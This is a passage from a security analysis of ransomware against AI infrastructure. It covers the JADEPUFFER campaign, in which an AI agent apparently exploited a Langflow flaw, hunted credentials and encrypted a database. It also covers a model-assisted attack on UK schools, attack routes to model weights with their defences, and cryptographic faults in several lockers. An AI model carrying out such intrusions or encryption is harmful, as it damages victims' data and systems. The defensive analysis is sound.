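Walton's point about the key is well supported. His point about the Bitcoin address assumes that the operator didn't control the wallet, which Clark could not establish. But the lost key also supports Sysdig's account. It is the kind of mistake to expect from an operator who let an agent run without checking its work, since someone who read each command before it ran could have noticed that the key wasn't being sent anywhere.

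Walton and Clark disagree less than the headlines suggest. Clark's claim is mainly about who carried out the steps, and Walton's is about who chose the target and bears responsibility, so both can be right. Morin combines the two claims in Sysdig's summary, "A human pointed AI at a target", but she then says the AI "did the rest autonomously", which leaves out the root password.

Walton was also commenting before the second campaign. ENCFORGE uses hybrid encryption, so the operator should be able to decrypt a paying victim's files. ZeroFox sees the correction as a sign that the operator learned from the first attack. That seems likely, but good encryption is no longer much evidence of a skilled author. The British seller in Anthropic's report had working hybrid encryption and apparently could not have written it without Claude.

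ZeroFox compares JADEPUFFER with two earlier cases reported by Anthropic, in which a criminal used Claude for extortion and a Chinese state-linked group used it to spy on about 30 targets. A person directed the extortion throughout, while Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the spying campaign. ZeroFox places JADEPUFFER nearer the autonomous end of this range and most criminals nearer the human-directed end. Nobody has published a comparable percentage for JADEPUFFER, and one would be hard to interpret. A count of steps would give almost no weight to the choice of victim, because that is a single decision and encrypting a database takes dozens of commands.

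### Whether the entry server was a decoy

Clark does not say in either report who owned the Langflow server. Several details suggest that it belonged to Sysdig and was there to attract attackers.

The clearest sign that the agent may have attacked a decoy server is in the first report, where Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail" and that the system logged it there as "a captured artifact". A jail is a closed environment that looks to an intruder like an ordinary machine. Researchers who run decoy servers would naturally use the word, but it would be an odd way to describe a customer's computer.

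The planted text is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because companies also put such text on real machines. Thinkst calls these files breadcrumbs and says they sit on a customer's production systems, where they direct an intruder to a decoy elsewhere. A real Langflow server could therefore have held one.

The operator came back after Sysdig had published its findings and found the server still open to the same flaw. A company that knew an intruder had used its server to destroy a database would normally have fixed the flaw or taken the machine offline, but researchers who wanted to see what the intruder did next had good reason to leave it alone.

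ZeroFox instead describes the server as part of "the original victim environment" and infers that the intruder had kept or regained access to a real organisation. But ZeroFox relied on Sysdig's reports and did not observe the machine itself. A stronger objection to the decoy explanation is that the server-monitoring software Sysdig sells could have produced similar recordings on a customer's system. A decoy is still the better explanation, although Sysdig's reports do not confirm it.

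The database server looks more like a real one. Clark calls it the victim's production server and has removed the names of its databases from the published code. Clark also says Sysdig's researchers did not know how an intruder could get the root password, which they probably would have known if Sysdig had built the database as bait.

Clark writes that the attacker used the Langflow machine to compromise the database. If the Langflow machine was a decoy and the database server was real, the agent may have destroyed a real company's data through a research machine. Researchers usually limit outgoing connections from decoys to prevent this, but Clark does not discuss what limits were in place. If the database was also a decoy, the 1,342 records belonged to nobody and the word "production" is misleading.

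The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted in July that no victim, police force or other security firm had independently confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* attributes most of what is known to Sysdig. There is no public record of who owned the database, whether the owner had a backup or whether anyone paid.

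Whether the Langflow server was a decoy matters even more for the second campaign, which took place on the same server. If it was, the agent was probably trying to encrypt files that nobody needed. ENCFORGE is real either way, because the researchers downloaded a copy from the attacker's server and analyzed it.

### The 3AM attack on British schools

A second company, Bitdefender, provides evidence from its investigation of an attack on a group of schools in the United Kingdom. The attacker was a 3AM affiliate, someone who carries out attacks with 3AM's ransomware. Baciu calls it the first such case Bitdefender has investigated. His evidence separates the human's work from the model's more clearly than anything published on JADEPUFFER.

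Apart from the program that encrypted files, the attacker used tools that come with Windows and a few that anyone can download. None of the techniques was new, but the way the attacker used them showed signs of a model. One command tried to contact Veeam, a common backup product, through a port and a login method that do not match the manufacturer's documentation, which is the sort of mistake models make when they write from memory. The attacker's scripts also labelled their own output, left files confirming that a step had finished, and came in numbered revisions.

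The timing of the commands is more persuasive. On 13 September the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker changed one part of it after another 49 seconds, then rewrote it for a different tool 47 seconds after that. The rewrite took no longer than the small change. Baciu found the same pattern in nine retries, which came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt regardless of how much the attacker had changed. New tasks took minutes to begin. Before the retries on 13 September, the attacker had been sending simpler commands two to 16 minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading and considering the output.

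Baciu concludes that a person was probably choosing each task and a model was handling the retries. His best example is how the attacker reached other schools. The schools kept separate directories of user accounts, and the attacker set up trusts between them so that an account from one school could log in at another. A trust works only if the settings on both sides match. The attacker then ran a series of tests and restarted the service that keeps the connection secure. Baciu thinks a model is well suited to this work because each error message helps with the next attempt, but he presents that as interpretation, not as a finding. Defenders could catch this step with an alert for new trusts, since administrators rarely create them and the alert takes little effort.

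Bitdefender could not examine the computer the attacker used, so Baciu doesn't know which model was involved, where it ran, or whether a person was copying messages between a chatbot and the victim's network. A delay of 40 seconds or more leaves enough time for that copying. JADEPUFFER's two commands in 31 seconds leave much less, which is stronger evidence of an automatic loop. The evidence of a real victim, however, is stronger in the schools attack.

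The schools attack also fits a forecast ZeroFox had made in August. It expected established ransomware groups to use AI for parts of an attack and keep people in charge of the rest, because their income depends on victims believing that payment will bring back the files. A lost key like JADEPUFFER's would damage that belief. ZeroFox thought newcomers with no reputation to protect were more likely to try fully autonomous attacks. One affiliate's attack is weak evidence for a forecast about a whole industry, and an affiliate's methods may differ from those of the group whose ransomware it uses.

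As of August, ZeroFox had found criminals selling chatbots without safeguards and stolen access to commercial models, but no packaged agent that could carry out a ransomware attack. It traced reports that well-known gangs had "confirmed AI agent integration" to marketing material. However, it warned that its view of criminal markets would not include private tools that groups built for themselves. Careless operators are more likely to get caught and written about, so the public cases may make criminals' agents look less capable than they are.

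## How attackers reach model storage and how to close each route

Ransomware can damage only the files it has permission to change, so an intruder who wants to hold a model to ransom needs a program or password that can write to the model's storage. Most AI developers have many of both. Training jobs save checkpoints there, tracking servers store finished models, and researchers copy weights in and out by hand. The intruder may start with a system that is much less well guarded than the storage. JADEPUFFER's agent, for example, broke into a Langflow server and searched it for passwords to other systems.

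### AI tools that face the internet

The flaw that JADEPUFFER's agent used, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. That code has the same access as Langflow, so an intruder can write to any folder of model weights that Langflow can write to. NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, appeared on 7 April 2025. On 5 May CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it.

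Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, and in July 2026 Clark advised users to install that version or a later one. Version 1.3.0 is no longer safe, because outsiders can use several newer flaws without logging in:

| Flaw | What an outsider could do | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code on the server | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Read any file that Langflow could open, including the key that signs its login tokens | 1.7.1 |
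| CVE-2026-93680 | Bypass security checks | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Run code on the server | 1.13.0 |

IBM, which makes Langflow, announced the last two on 28 October and offered no workaround, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*. Attackers were already using some of the others. CrowdSec (2026), in *CVE-2026-33497*, counted 275 internet addresses trying to exploit the file-reading flaw in the last two weeks of August. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks through another flaw that let outsiders run code. Updating does not stop an intruder who has already copied the signing key from making valid logins, so the owner has to replace the key too.

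GPUStack is closer to the weights than Langflow because it manages clusters of GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and serves models from them. It treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator, and outsiders could make their requests look local. In one common setup, where a web server on the same machine passed traffic on to GPUStack, every visitor's request looked local automatically.

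Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* that an intruder gained control over users and models, access keys that work from anywhere, the secrets of worker machines and cloud providers, and the ability to run code. In an attack described in GPUStack's advisory, intruders used their ability to run code to open remote sessions on a server running version 2.1.1.

The developers had released a fix, version 2.2.0, in June and published the advisory on 31 July, but the flaw didn't get a CVE number until 4 November. CISA listed it five days later. A team relying on a scanner that flags only flaws with CVE numbers would have stayed exposed for about four months after the fix came out. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recorded attempts to exploit the flaw in a diary entry published alongside DShield's *Macfinger ClickFix campaign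 sends DownTheDRAIN infostealer for macOS* (2026). The attempts came from an address that was also being used to look for other AI services. No public evidence connects the flaw to ransomware, and Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, notes that CISA lists its ransomware use as "Unknown".

Version 2.2.0 is already out of date as well. Cornelißen recommends 2.3.0, which fixes a later flaw that let local users forge administrator logins.

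Only some flaws in AI servers expose the model's files. CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass* describes a flaw that let outsiders use a model for free, which costs the owner money but doesn't harm the weights. EIP's *CVE-2025-63389* describes a flaw that is worse for storage because it let outsiders manage models without logging in to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama's management functions include deletion, so an attacker could delete models without malware.

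New flaws keep appearing in these tools, so the best control is to take them off the public internet and put them behind a VPN or a separate login system. This also helps against flaws that have no fix. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported such a flaw in LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate results for reuse. It was dangerous only if the server accepted connections from other machines.

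A private network also limits the damage from mistakes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an attack on a Sysdig customer that had accidentally exposed a training system to the internet with administrator rights and no login. The attacker needed no software flaw to upload a malicious script through the plugin feature of Open WebUI, a chat interface for models.

Netzwoche's *Malware liest Kontrollserver-Adresse aus einem Gedicht* (2026) reports that the PoeLLM malware has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, many of them running AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama.

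With this control, researchers have to log in an extra time, and every outside collaborator needs an account. Updates are more disruptive, because someone has to retest saved workflows each time in case the new version of Langflow changes how they behave. Teams still need the updates, since a private network does not stop an intruder who is already inside it.

### Secrets and default passwords

A server that stores no weights may still hold the credentials for the storage that does. MLflow, for example, needs access to the separate store that holds its large files. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026) describes a flaw that left part of MLflow open to people who hadn't logged in, even when password protection was on. The login page worked, so an administrator who tested it would have thought the server was safe. But anyone who could reach the server could submit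 new jobs, read the results of old ones and cancel running ones.

MLflow's developers released the fix on 20 February 2026, and CrowdSec saw the first attack on 20 July. A team that updated in those five months would have been safe from this flaw.

CrowdSec attributes 79% of the 352 attempts to infrastructure takeover, 17% to ransomware staging and 5% to data theft. The 17% is weak evidence that ransomware gangs are looking for models. It amounts to about 60 attempts, and CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, does not explain how it determined each attacker's aim. The published exploit is a single request that checks whether the server will answer, so people with very different aims could send the same request.

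Attackers can log in to some object stores with the factory password, as they could with the MinIO store in the first JADEPUFFER attack. Owners can change that password in a minute. They could not fix the flaw described in Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA AIStore AuthN Hard-coded Credentials Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), because the credentials were built into AIStore, NVIDIA's storage system for AI data. Only NVIDIA could remove them, and it did so in an update. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24270* (2026) describes another way to bypass AIStore's login, which could let an attacker tamper with the stored data.

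Restricting a store to certain network addresses is a useful extra protection, but it should not be the only one. In RustFS, another object store, a client could bypass such rules by misstating its own address, according to OSV's *GHSA-fc6g-2gcp-2qrq* (2026).

Clark advises owners to keep the keys to AI services out of Langflow's running environment and to replace every credential that a vulnerable server could have read. Langflow still needs a way to call models, and a common solution is a gateway that holds the real key and issues each application a limited one. This leaves fewer places where a thief can find the real key, but makes the gateway a more valuable target.

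Temporary credentials also help, because a stolen copy stops working within hours. But an intruder who stays on the server can request new ones, so a credential's permissions matter more than its lifetime. For example, a Langflow server that answers questions from company documents needs to read a vector index, but it has no reason to write to the bucket where the training team keeps its checkpoints.

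Short-lived credentials are inconvenient for researchers. A training run can last for weeks, and if its credentials fail to renew overnight, it can no longer save its work. Researchers also can't use one key to access everything from any notebook. Some will keep a permanent key in a file for testing unless the approved method is nearly as easy.

### Control of the container host

Running Langflow in a container should limit the damage from a break-in, but that protection is lost if the container can access the Docker socket, a special file through which programs send commands to Docker. Administrators sometimes allow this access so that the application in the container can start other containers, for instance to build software or run tests.

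Clark treats access to the socket as equivalent to root, the most powerful account on the host machine. Docker normally runs as root, and on request it will start a new container with special privileges and the host's whole disk attached. Whoever controls that container can overwrite any file on the host, including the weights of unrelated applications. Making the weights read-only in the original container does not help, because the new one has its own access to the disk. JADEPUFFER's agent was attempting this route in July.

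The fix is to keep the Docker socket out of application containers. Clark says Langflow doesn't need it. If an application does need Docker, a proxy between them can pass on only approved requests. The proxy must refuse requests to create containers with special privileges or with the host's disk attached, because an attacker could use such a container to take over the host.

Clark also recommends running Langflow under an ordinary account instead of root and blocking programs from starting in folders the application can write to. The second measure would obstruct a compiled locker such as ENCFORGE but would do less against scripts, because the Python interpreter sits in another folder and can read a script from anywhere.

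Attackers can also get in through laptops. SC Media's *Hackers Steal Your Car and Vulnerabilities* covers CVE-2025-9074, a flaw in Docker Desktop for Windows. It let software in a container reach Docker's controls over an internal network connection without a password, then take over the whole computer. Researchers had to update Docker Desktop to close this route, even if they had kept the Docker socket out of every container.

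Removing the socket mostly inconveniences people who build container images from inside other containers, because they then need a separate build service and may have to queue for it. Ordinary accounts cause smaller annoyances, such as installation scripts that fail because they were written to run as root.

### Poisoned software packages

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP inserted malware into several popular software packages, according to Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026). They included the security scanners Trivy and KICS; LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to different AI models; and Telnyx, a package for phone calls and messaging.

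A private network offers little protection here, because the victim's own systems download and run the malware. The malware has the same access as the program that installed it. Scanners often run inside automated build systems, which may hold the credentials for publishing software and models, and LiteLLM holds keys to AI services. On a training machine, a poisoned package would run with the permissions of the researcher who installed it and could overwrite that researcher's checkpoints.

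Soon after the attacks became public, a ransomware service called VECT announced a partnership with TeamPCP to exploit the affected companies. VECT also promised its ransomware to every registered member of BreachForums, a criminal forum. Most such services charge a fee or accept only criminals with a reputation. The partnership is worrying because it combined the access gained through the poisoned packages with ready-made ransomware.

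So far the results look modest. At the end of April, VECT's leak site listed two victims, both from the TeamPCP attacks. It had claimed two others in January, before those attacks. Leak sites undercount victims because gangs usually leave out those who pay, but two is still very few for packages with so many users. Check Point does not report that either victim lost a model. Anyone who did would have gained little by paying, because a fault in VECT's encryption makes large files unrecoverable. VECT had also promised "Cloud Lockers", which Check Point expects to attack cloud storage, where many developers keep their checkpoints.

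The usual defence is to pin each package by recording its exact version and a fingerprint of its contents, so that the installer rejects anything else. Pinning protects a team that already has a clean version, but not one that pins a poisoned version the first time it installs the package. Many teams therefore also wait about a week before accepting a new release, in the hope that someone else will find any malware first.

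Waiting to install new releases conflicts with the need to fix Langflow and GPUStack quickly. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes for exposed servers immediately and delay all other updates. Researchers will dislike the delay, since a new model may need a library version released the day before. They can try new versions on a separate machine with no access to the model store.

Build systems also need tighter permissions. A scanner has to read code, but it doesn't need write access to model storage. If its credentials don't include that access, a poisoned release of the scanner can't use them to encrypt the weights.

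### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can carry malware, just as a software package can. Pickle, Python's standard method of saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, which can include a command to run another program. PyTorch, the most common tool for training models, has long used pickle for its .pt and .pth files, so loading a malicious file can be enough to start an attack.

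Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes four such files, uploaded to Hugging Face from one suspicious account. When loaded, they ran commands that downloaded a remote-control program, which let the operator send commands to the machine and copy files from it. Rapid7 does not name any victims, and Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about the files.

They were also crude. Rapid7 lists the sizes of three of them, each either 495 or 1,583 bytes. That is far too small for a useful language model, so anyone who checked the size should have been suspicious. An attacker could add the same instructions to a working model of several gigabytes, and its size would look normal.

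Malicious code in a model file runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file, which on a training machine often include permission to change checkpoints. Safetensors files close this route because they contain no executable code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's ordinary loading function has also, by default, rebuilt only plain weights and a few simple types. Researchers can switch that protection off, and old tutorials may recommend this when a file will not load.

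Some models come with their own Python code, which can be malicious even if the weights are stored as safetensors. Many training programs also still save the optimizer state with pickle. Safetensors makes a file safe to open, but ransomware can encrypt it as easily as any other file.

Someone who needs an old pickle model should convert it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, then copy only the safetensors version to the training cluster. Conversion takes some effort and can fail if the file includes custom objects as well as weights. For a popular model, somebody has probably published a safetensors version already.

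### Encryption with the cloud provider's own tools

An intruder with the right cloud credentials can lock a model without running a ransomware program. In January 2025 the security firm Halcyon reported that an attacker it named Codefinger had locked two Amazon customers' data this way, using stolen credentials and a legitimate feature of Amazon S3.

The feature lets customers supply their own encryption key each time they store or read a file. Amazon encrypts the file with that key, then discards the key and keeps only a fingerprint that can't be used to recover it. Codefinger re-encrypted victims' files with a key that only it had, scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left a ransom note. Amazon had no flaw to fix because its systems worked as designed.

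The method suits large files such as checkpoints because Amazon's servers do the encryption. Security software on the victim's machines detects nothing, since no malicious program runs there. Encryption that the owner had already applied doesn't stop the attack either, because S3 decrypts the file for any credential with permission to read it, including a stolen one.

Amazon first advised customers to block the feature if they did not use it and to replace permanent credentials with temporary ones. In November 2025 it announced that, from April 2026, new buckets would refuse customer-supplied keys unless the owner switched the feature on. The same would apply to existing buckets in accounts with no data encrypted this way. Few AI developers will need the feature, and those who use it have to restrict it to the accounts that require it.

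The new default blocks Codefinger's exact method, but someone who can change a bucket's encryption settings can reverse the default. An intruder who can read and write files can also download each file, encrypt it elsewhere and upload it over the original. This is slower, and for a full checkpoint it could take hours in each direction. Amazon cannot prevent this without also preventing ordinary work, so the owner has to limit what each credential can do.

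### Who can read, add and delete

Some of these attacks give the intruder full control of a machine, and file permissions on that machine then mean very little. Permissions enforced by a separate storage service still hold, because root on a GPU server has no special power over the service. The intruder can do only what the credentials on the server allow. A sensible design therefore gives each program its own account on the storage service, with as few permissions as it can work with:

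| Account | Can read | Can add | Can replace or delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving process | The weights it serves | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training job | Its data, starting weights and own checkpoints | New checkpoints | Nothing |
| Release account | Finished checkpoints | Approved weights for serving | Nothing |
| Deletion account | File names and dates | Nothing | Old checkpoints and weights |

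Applications such as Langflow do not appear in the table, since they can send questions to the serving process without ever touching the weights.

Under this design, ransomware on a serving machine can encrypt the local copy of the weights, but the owner can download them again onto a clean machine. The model is offline for a while but does not need retraining. Ransomware on a training machine can ruin the current run's local files and fill the store with junk data, but earlier checkpoints survive. The design protects much less against theft, because a serving process has to read the weights, so an intruder who controls that process can copy them.

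A training job without permission to delete files can still destroy them, because most object stores replace the old file when a new one is saved under the same name. S3 can prevent this loss by refusing to save over a name already in use, or by keeping the previous version of each file, which only an account with a separate permission can erase. Permission to change the bucket's settings should also be reserved for that account. Codefinger scheduled its deletions through those settings, and an intruder could do the same without permission to delete files directly.

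An ordinary shared file system is less suitable because an account that can create files in a folder can normally delete them too, and a program can always overwrite files it owns. The training job can still save to the fast file system if a separate machine regularly copies finished checkpoints to the object store. The training machine then needs no credential for the long-term copies.

Researchers will notice the loss of automatic cleanup most. Training programs commonly delete old checkpoints to save space, but under this design they can do that only on the fast file system. If a training run for a 70-billion-parameter model copied a 980 GB checkpoint to the object store every hour, the copies would fill about 165 TB in a week. Copying one every six hours would reduce that to about 27 TB, but an attack could then destroy up to six hours of training progress. A scheduled job on a dedicated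 machine can use the deletion account to remove old checkpoints.

Anyone who wants to delete a failed experiment early has to ask someone or log in separately. A small team may find this excessive for experiments it could repeat in an afternoon, and could reasonably apply the rules only to the models it cannot risk losing.

At least one administrator has to be able to change the permissions, and an intruder who steals that administrator's login can remove all the restrictions. Only an immutable copy would then be safe.

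## What a locker does to model files and what can be recovered

How much of a model its owner can recover after a locker has run depends on whether anyone still holds a working key and how much of each file the locker changed. Some lockers lose the key through a programming mistake. Many skip most of a large file to save time, so an owner with no key and no backup may still have nearly all of the weights intact on disk.

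### How ENCFORGE works

ENCFORGE, the locker from the second JADEPUFFER campaign, chooses files by extension, using a list of about 180. Clark names 22 that belong to AI models or their data, including .pt and .pth (PyTorch), .safetensors, .gguf (mostly quantized models that people run on their own computers), .faiss (vector indexes from Meta's FAISS library) and .parquet (tables, often of training data).

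The program looks more like a general locker whose author took care to include AI files than one designed for AI infrastructure, although Clark concludes that it was designed for that purpose. His best evidence is the help text on adding extensions, which uses LoRA adapters and an obsolete language-model format as examples. Someone who was not thinking about AI would hardly choose those. But the 22 AI extensions make up only about an eighth of the list. The others that Clark names include Apple documents, spreadsheets and password stores, and the program has code for closing Outlook, Word and OneNote on Windows.

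By default, the program only scans the disk and reports what it finds. If the operator turns on encryption with a switch, the program closes any programs that have the target files open, encrypts selected regions of each file and adds .locked to the filename. It leaves a ransom note and deletes itself. If interrupted, it can resume without re-encrypting finished files.

Clark found no code in ENCFORGE for network connections or cloud storage. It can reach a shared drive that the machine treats as a folder, but it can't log in to an object store or send a copy of the model to anyone. Clark also saw no sign of theft by other means during the session, so the ransom demand relied on encryption alone.

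The copy Sysdig obtained runs on Linux but contains commands that delete Windows snapshots and turn off Windows recovery. These commands do nothing on a Linux training server, and Clark describes no Linux equivalent. Snapshots on such a server might therefore survive the locker, although an agent with control of the machine could still delete them.

### Whether ENCFORGE destroys models

ENCFORGE's hybrid encryption is reversible by design. It encrypts files with AES-256 and protects the AES key with a 2,048-bit RSA key pair, so whoever holds the private key should be able to recover the files. Clark writes that models "cannot be restored after they are wiped", but none of the functions he describes wipes a model. The title of his report describes ENCFORGE as "ransomware built to destroy AI models", which is accurate for a victim who has no backup and never gets the key. According to the ransom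 note, the attacker will delete the key if the victim does not get in touch within seven days.

A reversible design can still fail in practice, and there is no public record of anyone decrypting a file that ENCFORGE locked. It is also unclear how many keys the program uses, because Clark describes one AES key for each run in his text but one for each file in his comparison of the two campaigns. If a single key covers the whole run, a defender who copied it from the machine's memory while the locker was working could open every file.

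ENCFORGE encrypts files using AES in counter mode. The cipher turns the key and a starting value into a long stream of random-looking bytes, called a keystream, and combines it with the contents of the file. Combining the encrypted file with the same keystream restores the original. The starting value normally includes a nonce, a number that a program uses only once with any given key. The nonce does not have to be secret, but nobody can decrypt the file without it, so the locker has to save it somewhere.

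If a locker used the same key and nonce for two files, it would encrypt both with the same keystream. An owner with a clean copy of one file could then work out the keystream and use it to decrypt the other. AI developers often have a suitable file, since many keep a downloaded public model next to their own. Clark does not describe how ENCFORGE chooses its starting values, so it is unclear whether this would work.

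ENCFORGE's RSA public key is part of the program, so victims of the same copy share one key pair. If the private key leaked, it would help all of them. Clark published the public key, so a victim who still has the program can check whether it is the same version.

No one has yet confirmed a case of ENCFORGE encrypting a real victim's models. The Hacker News noted that Sysdig had not published a count of locked files and had not answered the outlet's questions about the wider campaign before the article was published.

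Some later accounts are less careful. *ENCFORGE Ransomware* (Srivastav, 2026) refers to disruption "following successful encryption" and lists data theft among the attack's techniques. It credits Sysdig for its technical details and adds no evidence that encryption succeeded or that data was stolen. No independent analysis of the program appears to be public, so everything known about its encryption comes from Clark.

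### Lockers that lose their own keys

The agent in the first JADEPUFFER attack never saved its encryption key, and finished ransomware can have the same fault. Sicarii, a ransomware service that began advertising in December 2025, creates a new RSA key pair each time it runs, uses it to encrypt the files and then discards the private key. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports this finding from Halcyon, which also described the Codefinger attacks.

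Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools, which could have contributed to the mistake. However, people made errors of this kind long before language models could program. Halcyon advises victims to assume that paying will not bring back their files unless someone independent confirms that the developers have fixed the fault.

IronChain makes the same mistake. According to *Ironchain* (2026) by RansomLook, a project that tracks ransomware groups, the private key exists only in the program's memory and disappears when the program ends. A defender who copied the memory in time might save the key, but it would not be enough to recover the files, because IronChain also changes them using random numbers that it never records.

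In Nitrogen's case the gang keeps its private key, but the key doesn't fit. The fault is in the version for ESXi, VMware's software for running virtual machines. A virtual machine's disk is normally one large file or a few, and everything stored inside, including any models, becomes unusable with it. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) explains how the encryption should work:

1. For each file, the malware creates a new key pair.
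2. It combines the file's private key with the gang's public key to produce a shared secret, which it uses to encrypt the file.
3. It saves the file's public key at the end of the file.
4. To decrypt, the gang combines its own private key with the file's public key, which produces the same secret.

Nitrogen's programmer stored another value in memory too close to the gang's public key. Writing that value replaces four bytes of the key with zeros before the encryption starts. The damaged key still works for encrypting files, but nobody has ever had the matching private key. Coveware says the gang would fail to decrypt even a test file.

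Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and so has an interest in telling victims that only a backup will help. But the evidence here is easy to check, because Coveware shows the exact instruction that damages the key and the contents of memory before and after that instruction runs.

### How VECT 2.0 loses its nonces

VECT 2.0, the ransomware service that partnered with TeamPCP, has a different kind of fault, in which the key can survive but most of the nonces are lost.

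Check Point Research found that VECT encrypts files of up to 131,072 bytes (128 KB) in one pass and saves the nonce at the end. A victim with the key can decrypt these files. In a larger file, VECT encrypts four regions of at most 32,768 bytes each, which begin at the start of the file and at one quarter, one half and three quarters of its length. VECT generates a new 12-byte nonce for each region but writes it over the previous one in memory, so it saves only the last. Without the other three nonces, nobody, including VECT's operators, can decrypt the first three regions.

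The Windows, Linux and ESXi versions all have this fault, as does an ESXi version from before the 2.0 release. RansomLook's separate analysis, *VECT 2.0 Ransomware*, confirms the fault in another Windows sample. RansomLook also found that this sample uses one fixed key for every file on every machine, so anyone with a copy of the program can extract the key and decrypt the small files without paying. RansomLook did not check whether other builds contain the same key.

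Check Point Research and RansomLook both overstate the damage to large files. Their own tables show that VECT leaves everything outside the four regions unencrypted, yet Check Point Research writes that the first three quarters of every large file are unrecoverable, and RansomLook puts the loss at roughly 75%. In RansomLook's example of a 1,048,576-byte file, about 896 KB stays readable and the three lost regions total 96 KB, or 9.4% of the file. The 75% figure is right only for files slightly above the 128 KB limit, where the four regions cover almost the whole file. For larger files, 75% is the share of the encrypted data that is lost.

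Whether a locker encrypts all of a file or only part of it matters a great deal for model weights. The files are enormous, and most of their contents are plain numbers that keep their meaning even if the numbers around them are lost. The difference hardly matters for a spreadsheet, which may be useless if even part of it is encrypted.

The Windows version of VECT encrypts every file it can reach except programs and parts of the operating system. VECT has no list of AI formats, but this version would damage a model's files even if its operator had never heard of the model.

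### A calculation for a 16 GB model

The figures in this part are a calculation from Check Point Research's description, not the result of an experiment. Take a single safetensors file of 16 billion bytes, which holds a model with about eight billion parameters at two bytes each. VECT would change these regions:

| Position in the file | Bytes changed | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 32,768 | The header, and possibly some weights | Unrecoverable |
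| 4 GB | 32,768 | 16,384 weights | Unrecoverable |
| 8 GB | 32,768 | 16,384 weights | Unrecoverable |
| 12 GB | 32,768 | 16,384 weights | Recoverable with the key |

VECT would change 131,072 bytes. Up to 98,304 of those, or about 0.0006% of the file, would be impossible to decrypt. The file's other 15,999,868,928 bytes would be unchanged.

The model would still fail to load, because the first region contains the header. According to docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, a safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the header's length, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number format, shape and position of each array of weights. The rest is raw data. Without the header, a program cannot locate where one array stops and the next begins.

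The header is short even for a big model, because its length depends on the number of arrays, not their size. A developer writing on Zenn, a Japanese programming site, measured the header of SmolLM-135M, a small language model, at 30,368 bytes. An eight-billion-parameter model with a similar number of arrays would have a header of about the same length. In SmolLM-135M, VECT's first region would cover the whole header and the next 2,392 bytes, enough for 598 of the model's 32-bit weights.

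### Rebuilding the file

Training changes the weights but not the layout, so another model with the same architecture can supply the header if the same software saved it in the same number format. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious source is the public base model. kshirol-dev's *File Formats*, a tutorial, notes that a program can fetch the header from a website without downloading any weights, so the owner would download only about 30 KB. The owner of a model with a unique design could run the training code to create an untrained model with the same arrays, save it and use its header.

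The repair would go roughly as follows, always on a copy of the damaged file:

1. Remove the 12-byte nonce that VECT added to the end.
2. Use the replacement header to work out how many bytes of weights there should be.
3. Count back that many bytes from the end of the file to find where the weights begin.
4. Put the replacement header in front of them.
5. Replace the weights in the regions that VECT encrypted.

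Counting from the end works even if the original header and the replacement differ slightly in length, which can happen when one file contains extra notes. If the original header was longer than VECT's first region, the text beyond that region should also match the replacement.

The last step matters because scrambled weights are worse than missing ones. Most large language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which one in every 256 possible bit patterns stands for infinity or "not a number". A scrambled region of 16,384 weights would contain about 64 of these values, and a single one can spread through the model's calculations and make every output meaningless.

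Replacing the scrambled values with zeros would at least stop this, but better replacements often exist. If the model was fine-tuned, the base model's weights at the same positions should be close to the lost ones, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. A developer who trained the model from scratch could use weights from an earlier checkpoint or approximate the lost ones from a quantized copy.

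The owner of a file damaged by ENCFORGE would also have to find the encrypted regions, because Clark does not give their size or position. Most ordinary weights are small numbers of similar magnitude, so certain byte values recur often, while encrypted data contains all byte values about equally often. A simple program could therefore scan the file and mark the stretches that look random. This would work less well on heavily quantized weights or compressed datasets, which already look fairly random.

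VECT does the same amount of damage to each large file, so the total depends on how many files a model is in:

| What VECT encrypts | Files | Unrecoverable at most | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 6.3 MB adapter | 1 | 98,304 bytes | 1.6% |
| A 16 GB model in one file | 1 | 98,304 bytes | 0.0006% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (141 GB) | 30 | 2.9 MB | 0.002% |
| A 980 GB training checkpoint | 64 | 6.3 MB | 0.0006% |

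An owner of the 30-file version would also have to replace 30 headers. The adapter loses by far the largest share, but it usually takes the least compute to retrain.

These percentages are low because of another fault in VECT. Its Linux and ESXi versions offer the operator three settings, the most thorough of which is supposed to encrypt every byte, but Check Point Research found that the program reads the setting and then ignores it. A corrected version could save all of its nonces, so victims who pay would be more likely to recover their files. It could also encrypt whole files, leaving no intact data to use in a repair.

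### Why a few weights can matter

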